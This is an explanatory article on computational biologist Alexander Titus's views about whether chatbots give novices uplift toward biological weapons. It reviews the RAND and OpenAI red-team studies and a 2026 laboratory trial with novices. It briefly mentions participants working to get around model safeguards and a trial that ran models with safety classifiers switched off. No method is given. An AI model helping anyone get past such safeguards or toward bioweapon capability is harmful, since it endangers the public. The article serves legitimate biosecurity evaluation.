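# Alexander Titus on whether large language models help people make biological weapons

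## What uplift means and who Alexander Titus is

Alexander Titus is a computational biologist who has worked on biotechnology policy for the US government and on artificial intelligence (AI) for drug companies. Since 2023 he has written about a dispute in AI policy over whether chatbots could help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), general AI systems that developers train mainly on text. An LLM can explain a scientific paper, answer follow-up questions and suggest why an experiment went wrong, and it does this for anyone with an account. Titus accepts that such help could matter for security, but he disagrees with how people measure it, and that disagreement depends on what "uplift" means.

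### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a language model than without it. Performance without the model is the baseline, which researchers usually measure with people who have only the internet, because almost anyone who could misuse a chatbot also has a search engine. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues define uplift as novices performing better with a model than with internet-only resources.

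Suppose that an LLM answers 80 of 100 biology questions correctly and that a person with an internet search answers 75. The uplift is 5 questions, because the person could already answer 75 with the search alone. Some researchers report a ratio instead of a difference, here 80 divided by 75, or about 1.07. The two measures can give very different impressions. If the scores were 4 and 2, the ratio would be 2, but the difference would be only 2 questions in 100.

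The example assumes that the person copies every answer from the model. Real users phrase questions badly, distrust some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. A person with the 80-point model might score only 70, making the uplift negative. A proper uplift study therefore tests people on both sides of the comparison, not the model alone. Uplift also depends on what people already know. A virologist who scores 90 unaided has little to gain from a model that scores 80. Studies of misuse mostly recruit novices, people with little or no training in laboratory biology, because the fear is that a model could supply the expertise they lack.

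When someone claims that an AI model increases biosecurity risks (the risks that harmful organisms and toxins pose to people), Titus first asks, "Compared to what baseline?" He wrote this in *Ep 08*, a 2024 essay in The Connected Ideas Project, the newsletter he founded.

### Knowledge, plans and laboratory work

People who ask whether chatbots "help" with biological weapons often combine three questions that each need a separate test: whether the model can supply correct knowledge, whether it improves a person's plan, and whether it improves what that person can do in a laboratory.

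An exam is enough to test a model's knowledge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score is remarkable, but it compares the model with experts and doesn't measure what a novice would gain from using it.

To learn whether a model improves a plan, researchers have to give people the model and see what they work out with it. Zhang and colleagues did this with computer-based tasks, comparing novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet. This comparison measures uplift in the proper sense, but a participant in such a study can earn full marks without doing any lab work.

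Success in a wet lab, where people handle living or chemical material, depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In *Ep 59*, a February 2026 essay from The Connected Ideas Project, Titus gave the examples of sterile technique, muscle memory and the ability to notice that a cell culture "looks off". He also pointed out that a published protocol may assume steps that its authors never wrote down. METR describes an eight-week trial that tested for uplift in a real laboratory with 153 novices.

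A good result on one of these tests does not guarantee a good result on the next. Titus's phrase for this is "capability is not impact". A model may do well in an exam while its user makes no progress in the laboratory because they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Reasoning backwards is just as unsafe, because a novice may fail in the laboratory for reasons other than lack of practice. In an analysis listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the research groups SecureBio and RAND found that LLMs frequently gave the trial's participants incorrect advice. A better plan could also still help someone who can recruit a person with laboratory skill.

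### Librarians and design tools

Titus separates LLMs from biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, sequences or other biological parts. Much of the public argument treats "AI" in biology as one technology. In *Ep 08* he compared LLMs to "incredibly sophisticated librarians" that compile and combine existing information but do not create new biological knowledge as such, "at least today". He likened the design tools to a team of expert scientists who work around the clock, and wrote that these tools hold "the real transformative potential" and need careful oversight.

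He had made the same distinction in a statement to the US Senate the year before. Titus (2023), in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as his example of a design tool. He explained that engineers use such tools to work on things like the protein in a drug or the genetic circuit in an industrial product. He concluded that the risks from LLMs and design tools will take different forms and that regulators should treat them differently.

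The distinction also affects what a fair baseline is. If LLMs are librarians, they can save a reader a lot of time but can only supply what has already been written, so the natural baseline is the internet, which holds much of the same information. The internet is a poor baseline for a design tool, because the molecule the tool proposes may be new. The comparison would have to be with what a trained scientist could design without the tool. In the Senate statement, Titus suggested a comparison of this kind, between sequences from an AI system and sequences from an expert. The likely users also differ. A novice can question a chatbot in plain English, but a design tool's output means little to someone who can't judge or build it.

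The line between language models and design tools is less clear than the librarian comparison suggests. In an earlier essay, *Ep 03*, Titus wrote of "large language models trained on biological data" that can generate protein sequences with specific functions. By his own definition these are design tools, so a model's group depends on its training data and output, not on whether it is called a language model. The librarian comparison is also dated, because o3 outscored most of the specialists at working out why an experiment failed, which is closer to an experienced colleague's job than a librarian's. In *Ep 59*, Titus predicted that laboratory automation will combine with AI in ways that "blur the line between text assistance and robotic execution".

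Specialists still find the division useful. In RAND's podcast interview *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (October 2026), the biologist Steph Guerra listed chatbots, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and biological tools that produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. Her interviewer mentioned an experiment in which scientists used AI models to design new viruses, which infect bacteria and not humans. That result lends some support to Titus's view that design tools need the closest oversight. However, an agent that could run such a tool for its user would weaken the division, because the user could then ask for a design in plain English, though the laboratory work would remain.

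### Titus's relevant roles

Titus holds a doctorate in quantitative biomedical sciences from Dartmouth College, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Alexander Titus, Ph.D*. In 2019 he became the first Principal Director for Biotechnology at the US Department of Defense, where his team produced the department's first overall biotechnology strategy. By December 2023 he was a principal scientist at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. He led a group there that developed benchmarks, or standard tests, of what AI systems can do in the life sciences. This work is closer to measuring uplift than the work he did in his other posts.

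He has also served on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises the US government, though he told the senators in 2023 that he spoke only for himself. He has served too on the AI and biosecurity committee of the National Academies, which advise the country on science. The National Academies asked that committee to study biological design tools and the data sets that train them, with a focus on transmissible threats that could cause epidemics or pandemics. That subject is narrower than the one he covers in his essays, so his seat on the committee lends more weight to his views on design tools than to his views on chatbots.

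The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Commissioner Bio* lists him as vice president of artificial intelligence and machine learning at Avidity Biosciences, a drug developer. He wrote in *Ep 08* that he had recently begun to lead AI work at a company seeking drugs for rare diseases, and that he was now "more convinced" of the danger of restricting AI tools unnecessarily. On 1 April 2026, Alloy Therapeutics (2026) announced that he had joined to lead Vigilance, a new division for biosecurity and the rapid development of treatments against biological threats. He was still a member of the national commission then. As of November 2026, Alloy Therapeutics' *Leadership* page lists him as chief technology officer of Alloy and chief executive of Vigilance.

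Titus's employers have thus had a stake in the question, though their interests have sometimes differed. Restrictions on AI in biology could hurt a drug developer, while a biosecurity business could benefit if governments take biological threats seriously. These interests are another reason to check his claims against the studies.

### His main texts

Most of Titus's writing on the subject appears in his newsletter, and many of the essays also have a podcast version. Titus, in *Tech, Policy, and our Lives*, the podcast's own page, describes the hosts as "two AI-generated moderators". What they say is not evidence of what he thinks, and only the signed text counts as his. The texts that bear on uplift are, in order of date:

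- 29 August 2023: Titus and Russell (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, a research paper, propose "violet teaming" and apply it to biotechnology.
- 11 October 2023: Titus (2023), in *Violet teaming and Strategic Cooperation on AI-Driven Innovation*, presented the same idea in slides for a meeting at the National Academies.
- 6 December 2023: the written statement for the Senate's AI Insight Forum, in which Titus asks for measurements of risk against a baseline.
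- 2024: *Ep 03*, in which Titus introduces the National Academies study while the committee is still at work.
- 2024: *Ep 08*, the essay in The Connected Ideas Project that contains the comparison with librarians.
- March 2025: The Connected Ideas Project's *Ep 28*, his personal reading of the National Academies report, a week after its release.
- About January 2026: The Connected Ideas Project's *Ep 54*, a sketch of a meeting between people who want to speed up AI in biology and people who fear catastrophe.
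- 10 February 2026: *Ep 57*, in which Titus asks who should sort technologies into green, orange and red zones of risk, and why reasonable people disagree about it.
- 24 February 2026: *Ep 59*, his response in The Connected Ideas Project to the laboratory trial with novices.
- 7 April 2026: The Connected Ideas Project's *Biosecurity with a Builder Hat On* (2026), in which he explains his move to Vigilance and argues that readiness to respond matters more as control over access becomes harder.
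- 14 April 2026: *Ep 63*, "The Tempo Thesis", in which Titus mentions his work at Vigilance and argues that institutions must detect and answer a biological threat within the time it takes to double.

### Violet teaming

A red team plays the attacker to find out what harm a system could help with, and a blue team builds defences. Titus and Russell cite Aviv Ovadya for the idea of combining attack and defence with ethical and social considerations, and they want designers to deal with all of these while developing a technology. One of their examples is a biological AI model that screens DNA or protein sequences for hazards as it generates them, before anyone could make the material.

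Titus told the Senate that economists, ethicists, healthcare providers and others should advise policymakers alongside AI developers and biosecurity specialists, because restrictions also have downsides. By 2026 he was using "violet teaming" more loosely than it was defined in 2023. In *Ep 59* he called the laboratory trial "Violet Teaming in Practice" because, he said, it measured real-world uplift and so brought evidence into design and governance. But a trial can measure what novices achieve without building any defence, which the 2023 definition called for.

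## Titus's demand for a baseline, and the RAND and OpenAI studies

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that "can't be found on Google or in textbooks". He said AI tools could already fill in some of those steps, as ThePrint reported. This is a claim about uplift, because it compares a model with the internet. That December, in written evidence to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios", Titus asked for tests of such claims.

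### The argument of the Senate statement

Titus (2023) began with two mistakes policymakers could make. They could see a danger that does not exist and restrict useful research (a false positive), or miss a real danger and let the technology advance with no way of measuring it (a false negative). He argued that to avoid both mistakes, they need to know how much AI adds to the risks that already exist without it.

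Titus had spoken to numerous red-teamers, who test models by playing the attacker. Every assessment he had seen indicated that LLMs could assemble information useful for a biological attack, and he did not dispute this. He asked each team how much of that information was already on the internet, and how much the model increased risk beyond today's level. To his knowledge, nobody had yet made these comparisons, so he considered the red-team findings important but incomplete, and a reason to measure further. He conceded that "we cannot prove an absence of risk" and that researchers can only track how the risk changes.

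His two questions need different kinds of evidence. A researcher can answer the first by searching online for the facts in a model's output. The second needs an experiment with people, because a model might help a novice even if every fact it supplies is on the internet. Those facts may be spread across dozens of papers that the novice would never find or understand.

Titus was right that nobody had published such a comparison, but researchers were already working on it. RAND's researchers had been questioning models since at least August 2023. In his statement to the same forum, Casagrande (2023), the executive chair of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, wrote that his firm's work with LLM developers included "running controlled experiments". The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* also lists Aleksander Madry of OpenAI. Eight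 weeks after the forum, OpenAI published its study, which both men co-wrote.

### Known threats and new ones

Titus asked the senators to separate "operational" biology from "unknown unknowns". He used "operational" for assistance with designing and spreading biological weapons, which the red-teamers had tested, and "unknown unknowns" for completely new biological threats that nobody has prepared for.

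Most of the measurements he proposed concern new threats. He wanted researchers to test how well AI systems generate completely new sequences rather than improve existing ones. If a model could design a pathogen with a trait unknown in nature, and experiments confirmed it, he would count that as evidence of risk. He also wanted to know whether AI-generated sequences get past the screening at DNA synthesis companies more easily than an expert's do.

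These tests would reveal little about a novice with a chatbot, who is more likely to copy a known threat than to invent one. Titus's only proposal that directly addresses that worry is a method for determining how easily people can find an LLM's information on the open internet. He listed it among the measures for new threats, although it fits known ones better. OpenAI has since expressed a similar concern. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in 2025 that the company worried more about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with", Futurism reported.

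### RAND's red-team study

RAND published an interim report in October 2023. It found that LLMs could produce worrying text but left their effect on a real operation to later research, according to a summary preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*. The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024), compared attack plans that people wrote with and without an LLM.

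The researchers formed 12 main teams of three people and gave each team one of four fictional attackers to play, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. For each attacker, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two LLMs, which RAND identified only as A and B. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of LLMs, so the teams were not made up of novices.

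Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, discussed their reasons at a two-day meeting and then gave final scores. RAND multiplied the scores for biology and operations and took the square root to get a "viability" score. This geometric mean gives an uneven plan a lower score than an ordinary average would, since a well-organised attack with unworkable biology would still fail. One team with LLM A scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a viability score of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

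The last column of the table gives the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the LLM had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Teams | Biology | Operations | Viability | Difference in viability from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 | – | – |
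| LLM A and internet (4 teams) | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| LLM B and internet (4 teams) | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| All LLM teams (8 teams) | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The teams with an LLM did slightly worse on average, but none of the differences was significant. No plan came near the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

The chat logs and interviews suggest why the models helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. A model with the same knowledge but weaker safeguards might therefore have helped more.

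RAND added three teams to one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, so they were the closest to novices in the study. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest results. No comparable team worked without an LLM, so these scores cannot show whether the models helped novices.

The third extra team was skilled at getting around LLM safeguards, and it scored highest, at 5.24. RAND credited the team's careful reading of the academic literature rather than the model. Only four judges scored its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than access to an LLM.

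### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

A week after RAND publicised its results, OpenAI released *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which describes an experiment with more people and shorter tasks. The participants were 50 experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and the median participant finished in about three.

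Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an idea to releasing an agent. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn a complete process. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the written answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how difficult they found the tasks.

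With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and their completeness by 0.82. The students' accuracy rose by 0.25 and their completeness by 0.41. None of the differences was statistically significant under OpenAI's chosen test, and it found no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty. OpenAI described the effect on accuracy as "at most a mild uplift".

The experts appear to have gained more than the students, but the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The difference in models, rather than in expertise, may therefore explain the gap. The students were also better educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so they are a poor stand-in for novices.

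The gains in completeness are uncertain for another reason. OpenAI pointed out that LLMs tend to write long answers, whereas a person who finds a detail online may not write it down.

Participants who missed an early step earned no accuracy points for the more advanced steps, even if they got those right. OpenAI reasoned that failure at a basic step would prevent success later. Walsh (2024), a biosecurity researcher who reviewed both studies, objected that someone with one early mistake could score about the same as someone who had found nothing correct. This matters for uplift because the person with one early mistake may need to correct only that error.

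### What a non-significant result means

OpenAI's result was not significant partly because of how the company analysed it. If researchers make many comparisons, chance alone will probably make some look significant. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons a p-value must fall below 0.005 instead of 0.05. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the company had tested only that, without a correction. Walsh reported that critics objected to the correction for this reason. Their objection is strong if accuracy was the main question from the start, but much weaker if someone chose it after seeing the results.

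Even without this dispute, a non-significant result would mean only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may also be compatible with a sizeable one. For a simple comparison between the eight LLM teams and the four others, RAND's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The LLMs could have made plans much worse, or improved them by more than a fifth over the internet-only average.

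This is because the samples were small. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their study could detect a difference of about 1 point, and that they would need ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. OpenAI likewise wrote that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. Larger studies could have found the same differences to be statistically significant or shown that they came from chance, so these two studies neither prove nor rule out that the models helped.

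OpenAI added that common statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, whereas in tests for dangerous capabilities a false negative may do far more harm. Titus had warned the Senate about both errors. If policymakers waited for a statistically significant result before acting, they would be well protected against false positives but poorly protected against false negatives. Titus does not ask them to wait in his statement, but he also does not specify how strong the evidence should be.

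### The two studies by Titus's own standard

Titus does not appear to have commented on either study. His Senate statement came before both, and he names neither in *Ep 08* from The Connected Ideas Project, the later essay in which he repeats his question about the baseline. Any conclusion about the studies drawn from his standard is therefore an inference.

The findings of both studies answer his question about the internet and support his suspicion. RAND's researchers judged that the most troubling outputs "generally mirror information readily available online". OpenAI found that instructions and troubleshooting tips for dangerous work could be found quickly online without AI. A red team that gets alarming text from a chatbot has therefore not yet shown that the chatbot adds to the risk.

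His question about added risk is harder, and the studies answer only part of it. RAND measured plans and OpenAI measured written answers. The 2026 trial was the first sizeable test of novices in a laboratory. Walsh wrote that RAND may have overstated its result when it announced that LLMs do not increase the risk of an attack. RAND was more careful in the report itself, writing that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

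A baseline lets policymakers measure uplift, but they must also decide how much should cause alarm, and there is no agreement on that. OpenAI used an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a provisional level of concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, though again the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI admitted that it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous. In *Ep 08* Titus wanted experts to work out how to respond to a given result, but he proposed no figure.

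The age of the models also limits both studies. RAND tested LLMs from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology. At RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* against relying on safety assessments that use inadequate benchmarks. OpenAI's forecast is not a measured comparison, so Titus could fairly put his question to the company again, but nobody can use results from 2023 to answer it for a newer model.

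## Laboratory work as the limit, and the 2026 trial with novices

Titus argued in March 2025 that laboratory work is harder than the planning and writing that RAND and OpenAI tested. In February 2026, he could compare this argument with results from a trial of 153 novices working in a laboratory.

### The March 2025 argument and the National Academies report

In *The Real Risks, and Real Promise, of AI in Biotech* (The Connected Ideas Project, listed earlier as *Ep 28*), Titus wrote that AI tools help most with design and do little to remove the physical obstacles to building and testing. He added that nobody has the data to train a model to predict accurately how well a virus would spread or how ill it would make people. Even the best AI systems for drug discovery, he wrote, still need teams of experts to interpret their output and run experiments. He called the idea that AI will let amateurs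 develop sophisticated biological threats "highly speculative", and the risks of AI "often overstated" compared with its limitations.

Titus was commenting on *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies report by a committee he had served on. The committee described the engineering of living things as a cycle in which scientists design something, build it, test it and learn from the result. It assessed how much biological design tools add to what people can do at each stage, and found the largest increase before laboratory work begins, when scientists look for ideas and draw up a design.

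| Subject | The committee's finding | Titus's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins | Current tools can do this, and some designs may evade DNA synthesis screening, but the harm would probably be local | AI can optimise the design of molecules, including potential toxins |
| Making a known pathogen more harmful | Tools may be able to model a few specific features, but the data are insufficient | A significant increase in virulence is "far beyond" current AI |
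| Designing a new virus | No available tool can do this | Also "far beyond" current AI |
| Building and testing | Tools do "not necessarily reduce" the bottlenecks, though automated laboratories may do so in future | Tools do little to eliminate the bottlenecks |
| Amateurs with general chatbots | Outside the study | AI enabling amateurs is "highly speculative" |

Titus and the committee largely agree about design and building, but Titus is firmer about virulence. He also left out the finding that AI-designed toxins may get past screening, though he had asked the Senate to have that risk measured.

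Titus goes furthest beyond the committee when he writes about amateurs, and "highly speculative" is his own judgement. The committee excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude from its study and wrote that its report was not a threat assessment, though it did mention the worry that someone could use a general LLM to make a weapon with less expertise. It also criticised an early study in which students questioned chatbots, because the students' prompts were so detailed that they may have contained the information the students were asking for. That is a fair objection to one study, but it is not evidence that chatbots don't help.

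The committee also expected its findings to become outdated. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government watches for new data and capabilities and reassesses the risk when they appear. Scientists have since used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, which is one such development.

Even if design tools stay as limited as the committee found them, a chatbot might still help a novice repeat known work. Someone who copies a published experiment doesn't need to invent a virus or predict how it will spread, so the shortage of training data is a barrier only to new threats. The novice still has to build and test, but a chatbot, unlike a design tool, can give advice on that work.

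Titus himself described help of this kind in The Connected Ideas Project's *At the Frontier of Biology, Language Models Are the Lab Techs* in the summer of 2025. He praised CRISPR-GPT, an LLM agent that plans gene-editing experiments. Two researchers new to gene editing had used it and succeeded on their first attempt. One, a junior PhD student, edited four genes in human lung cancer cells with more than 80% efficiency. Titus wrote that such a system lowers the barrier to carrying out an experiment as well as to understanding it.

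This example fits poorly with his dismissal of amateurs four months earlier but does not refute it. A PhD student has a laboratory and some training, and editing genes in cells is not making a weapon. The example also does not meet Titus's own standard, because he gave no results for similar beginners working without the agent.

### What the novices did

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a trial with such a comparison. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone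 first received four hours of training in using LLMs.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks: pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. Together the tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept them separate. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

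The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few participants succeeded that this comparison is not very informative. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with LLMs. They calculated that, at the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

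They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they added after the trial. The model estimates how probable different sizes of the effect are. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right. The ratios in the table are the success rate with LLMs divided by the rate without, so 1 means no effect. The interval in the first row is an ordinary confidence interval.

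| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval | Probability that LLMs helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | – |
| Core sequence, model estimate | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 77.8% |
| Typical single task, model estimate | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 85.5% |

LLMs seem to have helped most with cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with them and 55.3% without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The LLM group also finished this task about six days earlier.

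The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps. At every step except the last one in cloning, the LLM group had a higher completion rate. So people with LLMs tended to get further even when they did not finish a task, which a count of completed tasks would not show.

### Titus's reading of the trial

Titus responded on 24 February 2026, six days after the date on the paper, in The Connected Ideas Project's *A New Study Taking Responsible Innovation From Benchmarks to Benchwork* (listed earlier as *Ep 59*). He summed up the effect of the LLMs as "not a revolution" and added, "But not nothing." He welcomed the trial as an example of violet teaming. He considered its most important result to be the gap between how well models do on biology benchmarks and how much they help people in a laboratory. He was also struck that people who used LLMs more did not clearly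 do better, and concluded that risk depends on users and interfaces as well as on models.

"Not a revolution" fairly describes what mid-2025 chatbots did for these novices, and "not nothing" is probably right too, given the cell culture results and the progress through the smaller steps. But Titus went further and told policymakers that "there is measurable uplift". The interval around the estimated ratio of 1.42 includes no effect and also harm, since it includes 0.74, which would mean that LLMs made success about a quarter less likely. Under the statistical model, there is roughly a one in seven chance that LLMs did not help at all.

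The result on heavier use is weaker than it sounds, because Hong and colleagues tested it only for cell culture and the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a sizeable benefit. Participants also chose how much to use the models. Those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking.

### From one task to a whole project

Titus thought the upper end of the interval, about 2.6, "matters enormously for policy calibration". He wanted policymakers to know whether they faced a tenfold increase, a twofold increase or something close to noise. The figure appears to rule out a tenfold increase, but only for a single task.

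Suppose that a project has three steps and that a novice with only the internet has a 30% chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at the others no more likely, the chance of completing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. An LLM that multiplies each chance by 1.4 raises it to 42%. The chance of completing the project is then 7.4%, which is about 2.7 times as high. In general, a ratio of *r* at each of three independent steps gives a ratio of *r*³ for the project:

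- the central estimate becomes 1.4³, or about 2.7
- the lower end of the interval becomes 0.74³, or about 0.4
- the upper end becomes 2.62³, or about 18

A limit of 2.6 per task is therefore compatible with an eighteenfold increase for a project, well above the tenfold increase that seemed to be ruled out.

The figure of 18 requires the highest plausible ratio at every step, which is impossible for a task like cell culture. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it, so even a perfect success rate in the other group would have given a ratio of only 1.8. Real steps are also unlikely to be independent, because someone who is careful at one is probably careful at the next. If exactly the same people succeeded at every step, the ratio for the whole project would stay at 1.4.

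The trial did not show this multiplication. The LLM group did slightly worse on the core sequence, and the model's estimate for that sequence was 1.32, a little below the estimate for one task. The calculation is a reason not to treat 2.6 as the limit for a whole project, but it does not predict how much LLMs would help with one.

The figure also does not apply to later models. Participants received GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and the trial included no newer models. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Titus knew this too, and wrote that "the uplift curve will move".

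### The gap between computer and laboratory

The contrast is sharpest with a study by Zhang and colleagues, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that helps developers train and test AI. The study used models of the same generation and two groups of novices, who worked only at computers. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with LLMs and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with LLMs or with only the internet. The study covered eight sets of tasks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

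Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results. The experts could use the internet but not LLMs, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than the novices with LLMs, which suggests that the novices did not use them as well as they could have.

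The whole interval lies above 2.62, the top of the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for a laboratory task. This supports Titus's claim of a gap, although the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, which an LLM can supply directly. Their sample was also small, and some participants had tested LLMs before.

Titus attributed the gap largely to tacit knowledge, writing that "biology is embodied". Some evidence from the trial supports him. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show what a technique should look like. The LLM group also became somewhat less confident in the models between the second week and the eighth, while the internet-only group grew more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

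Other results are evidence against the tacit knowledge explanation. Cell culture depends on several of the skills Titus gave as examples, such as sterile technique, yet most of the internet-only group succeeded at it without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. Participants did much worse at cloning, where the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with LLMs requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

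SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models often gave bad advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also reported that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Better advice would not improve a novice's manual skill, but it could remove the errors that held people back in cloning. If those errors explain much of the gap, it may narrow as models improve, though only another trial could show by how much.

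Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience offers much protection, an objection Brent and McKelvey had also raised. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since five people, about one in fifteen, completed the core sequence without an LLM after eight weeks of part-time work. But the researchers had given them an equipped laboratory and materials, and had simplified some tasks. The trial therefore did not test whether people could obtain and set up everything they would need before starting, which Titus counts among the physical bottlenecks.

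### Titus's six proposals

Titus called the trial "the first serious step" and, in the same essay for The Connected Ideas Project, suggested six ways to build on it:

- Run the trial for longer than eight weeks, to see whether early progress leads to more completed tasks.
- Have novices combine the steps into one project, with suitable safety controls.
- Repeat the same trial every year with new models.
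- Test interfaces that guide the user, such as structured prompts, augmented reality and automatic error checks.
- Run the trial with trained biologists alongside novices.
- Record errors, near misses, safety lapses and how well people's confidence matches their results, as well as whether they finish.

Repeating the trial every year would do the most to keep the evidence current. A single combined project would replace the multiplication above with a measurement, but it would be hard to run safely. Hong and colleagues deliberately chose unconnected tasks so that nobody would learn a complete process with dangerous material. A combined project would need an equally harmless substitute, and the more harmless the substitute is, the less it may reveal about a real attack.

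None of the six proposals includes recruiting more participants, although low statistical power was one of the trial's main weaknesses. A longer trial might help indirectly by letting more people finish. But if completion stayed near 6%, a repeat with 153 people could again miss a doubling of the odds, and in a yearly series of such trials, the effect of a better model would be hard to distinguish from chance.

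## Where Titus stands between the alarmed and the sceptical

Titus has judged the risk from AI in biology in three different ways. In December 2023 he told the Senate that nobody had measured how much AI added to biological risk. In March 2025 he called the risk from AI "often overstated", and in February 2026 he saw "modest uplift under the conditions studied". He may have changed his mind, or he may have applied the same standard to new evidence.

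### One standard, with a lapse

In 2023 Titus commented on what researchers had tested, in 2025 on a National Academies report about design tools, and in 2026 on a trial with chatbots. The three views are compatible. He has also long placed himself between the alarmed and the sceptical. In The Connected Ideas Project's *Anticipating Biological Risk*, written before the March 2025 essay, he praised the policy researcher Steph Batalis for avoiding an "accelerationist or doom" view. He also welcomed her call for layers of safeguards, such as disease surveillance and closer oversight of research and materials.

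The March 2025 judgement fits his standard badly, because someone who insists on measurement can call an unmeasured risk unknown but cannot say that other people overstate it. The National Academies report gave him evidence about design tools but not about general chatbots. By the summer, before the trial's results appeared, he was less dismissive of what amateurs might do. Writing about the gene-editing agent CRISPR-GPT in The Connected Ideas Project, he imagined a "solo biohacker in a community space" using such a system, and warned that technical safeguards would not solve every problem.

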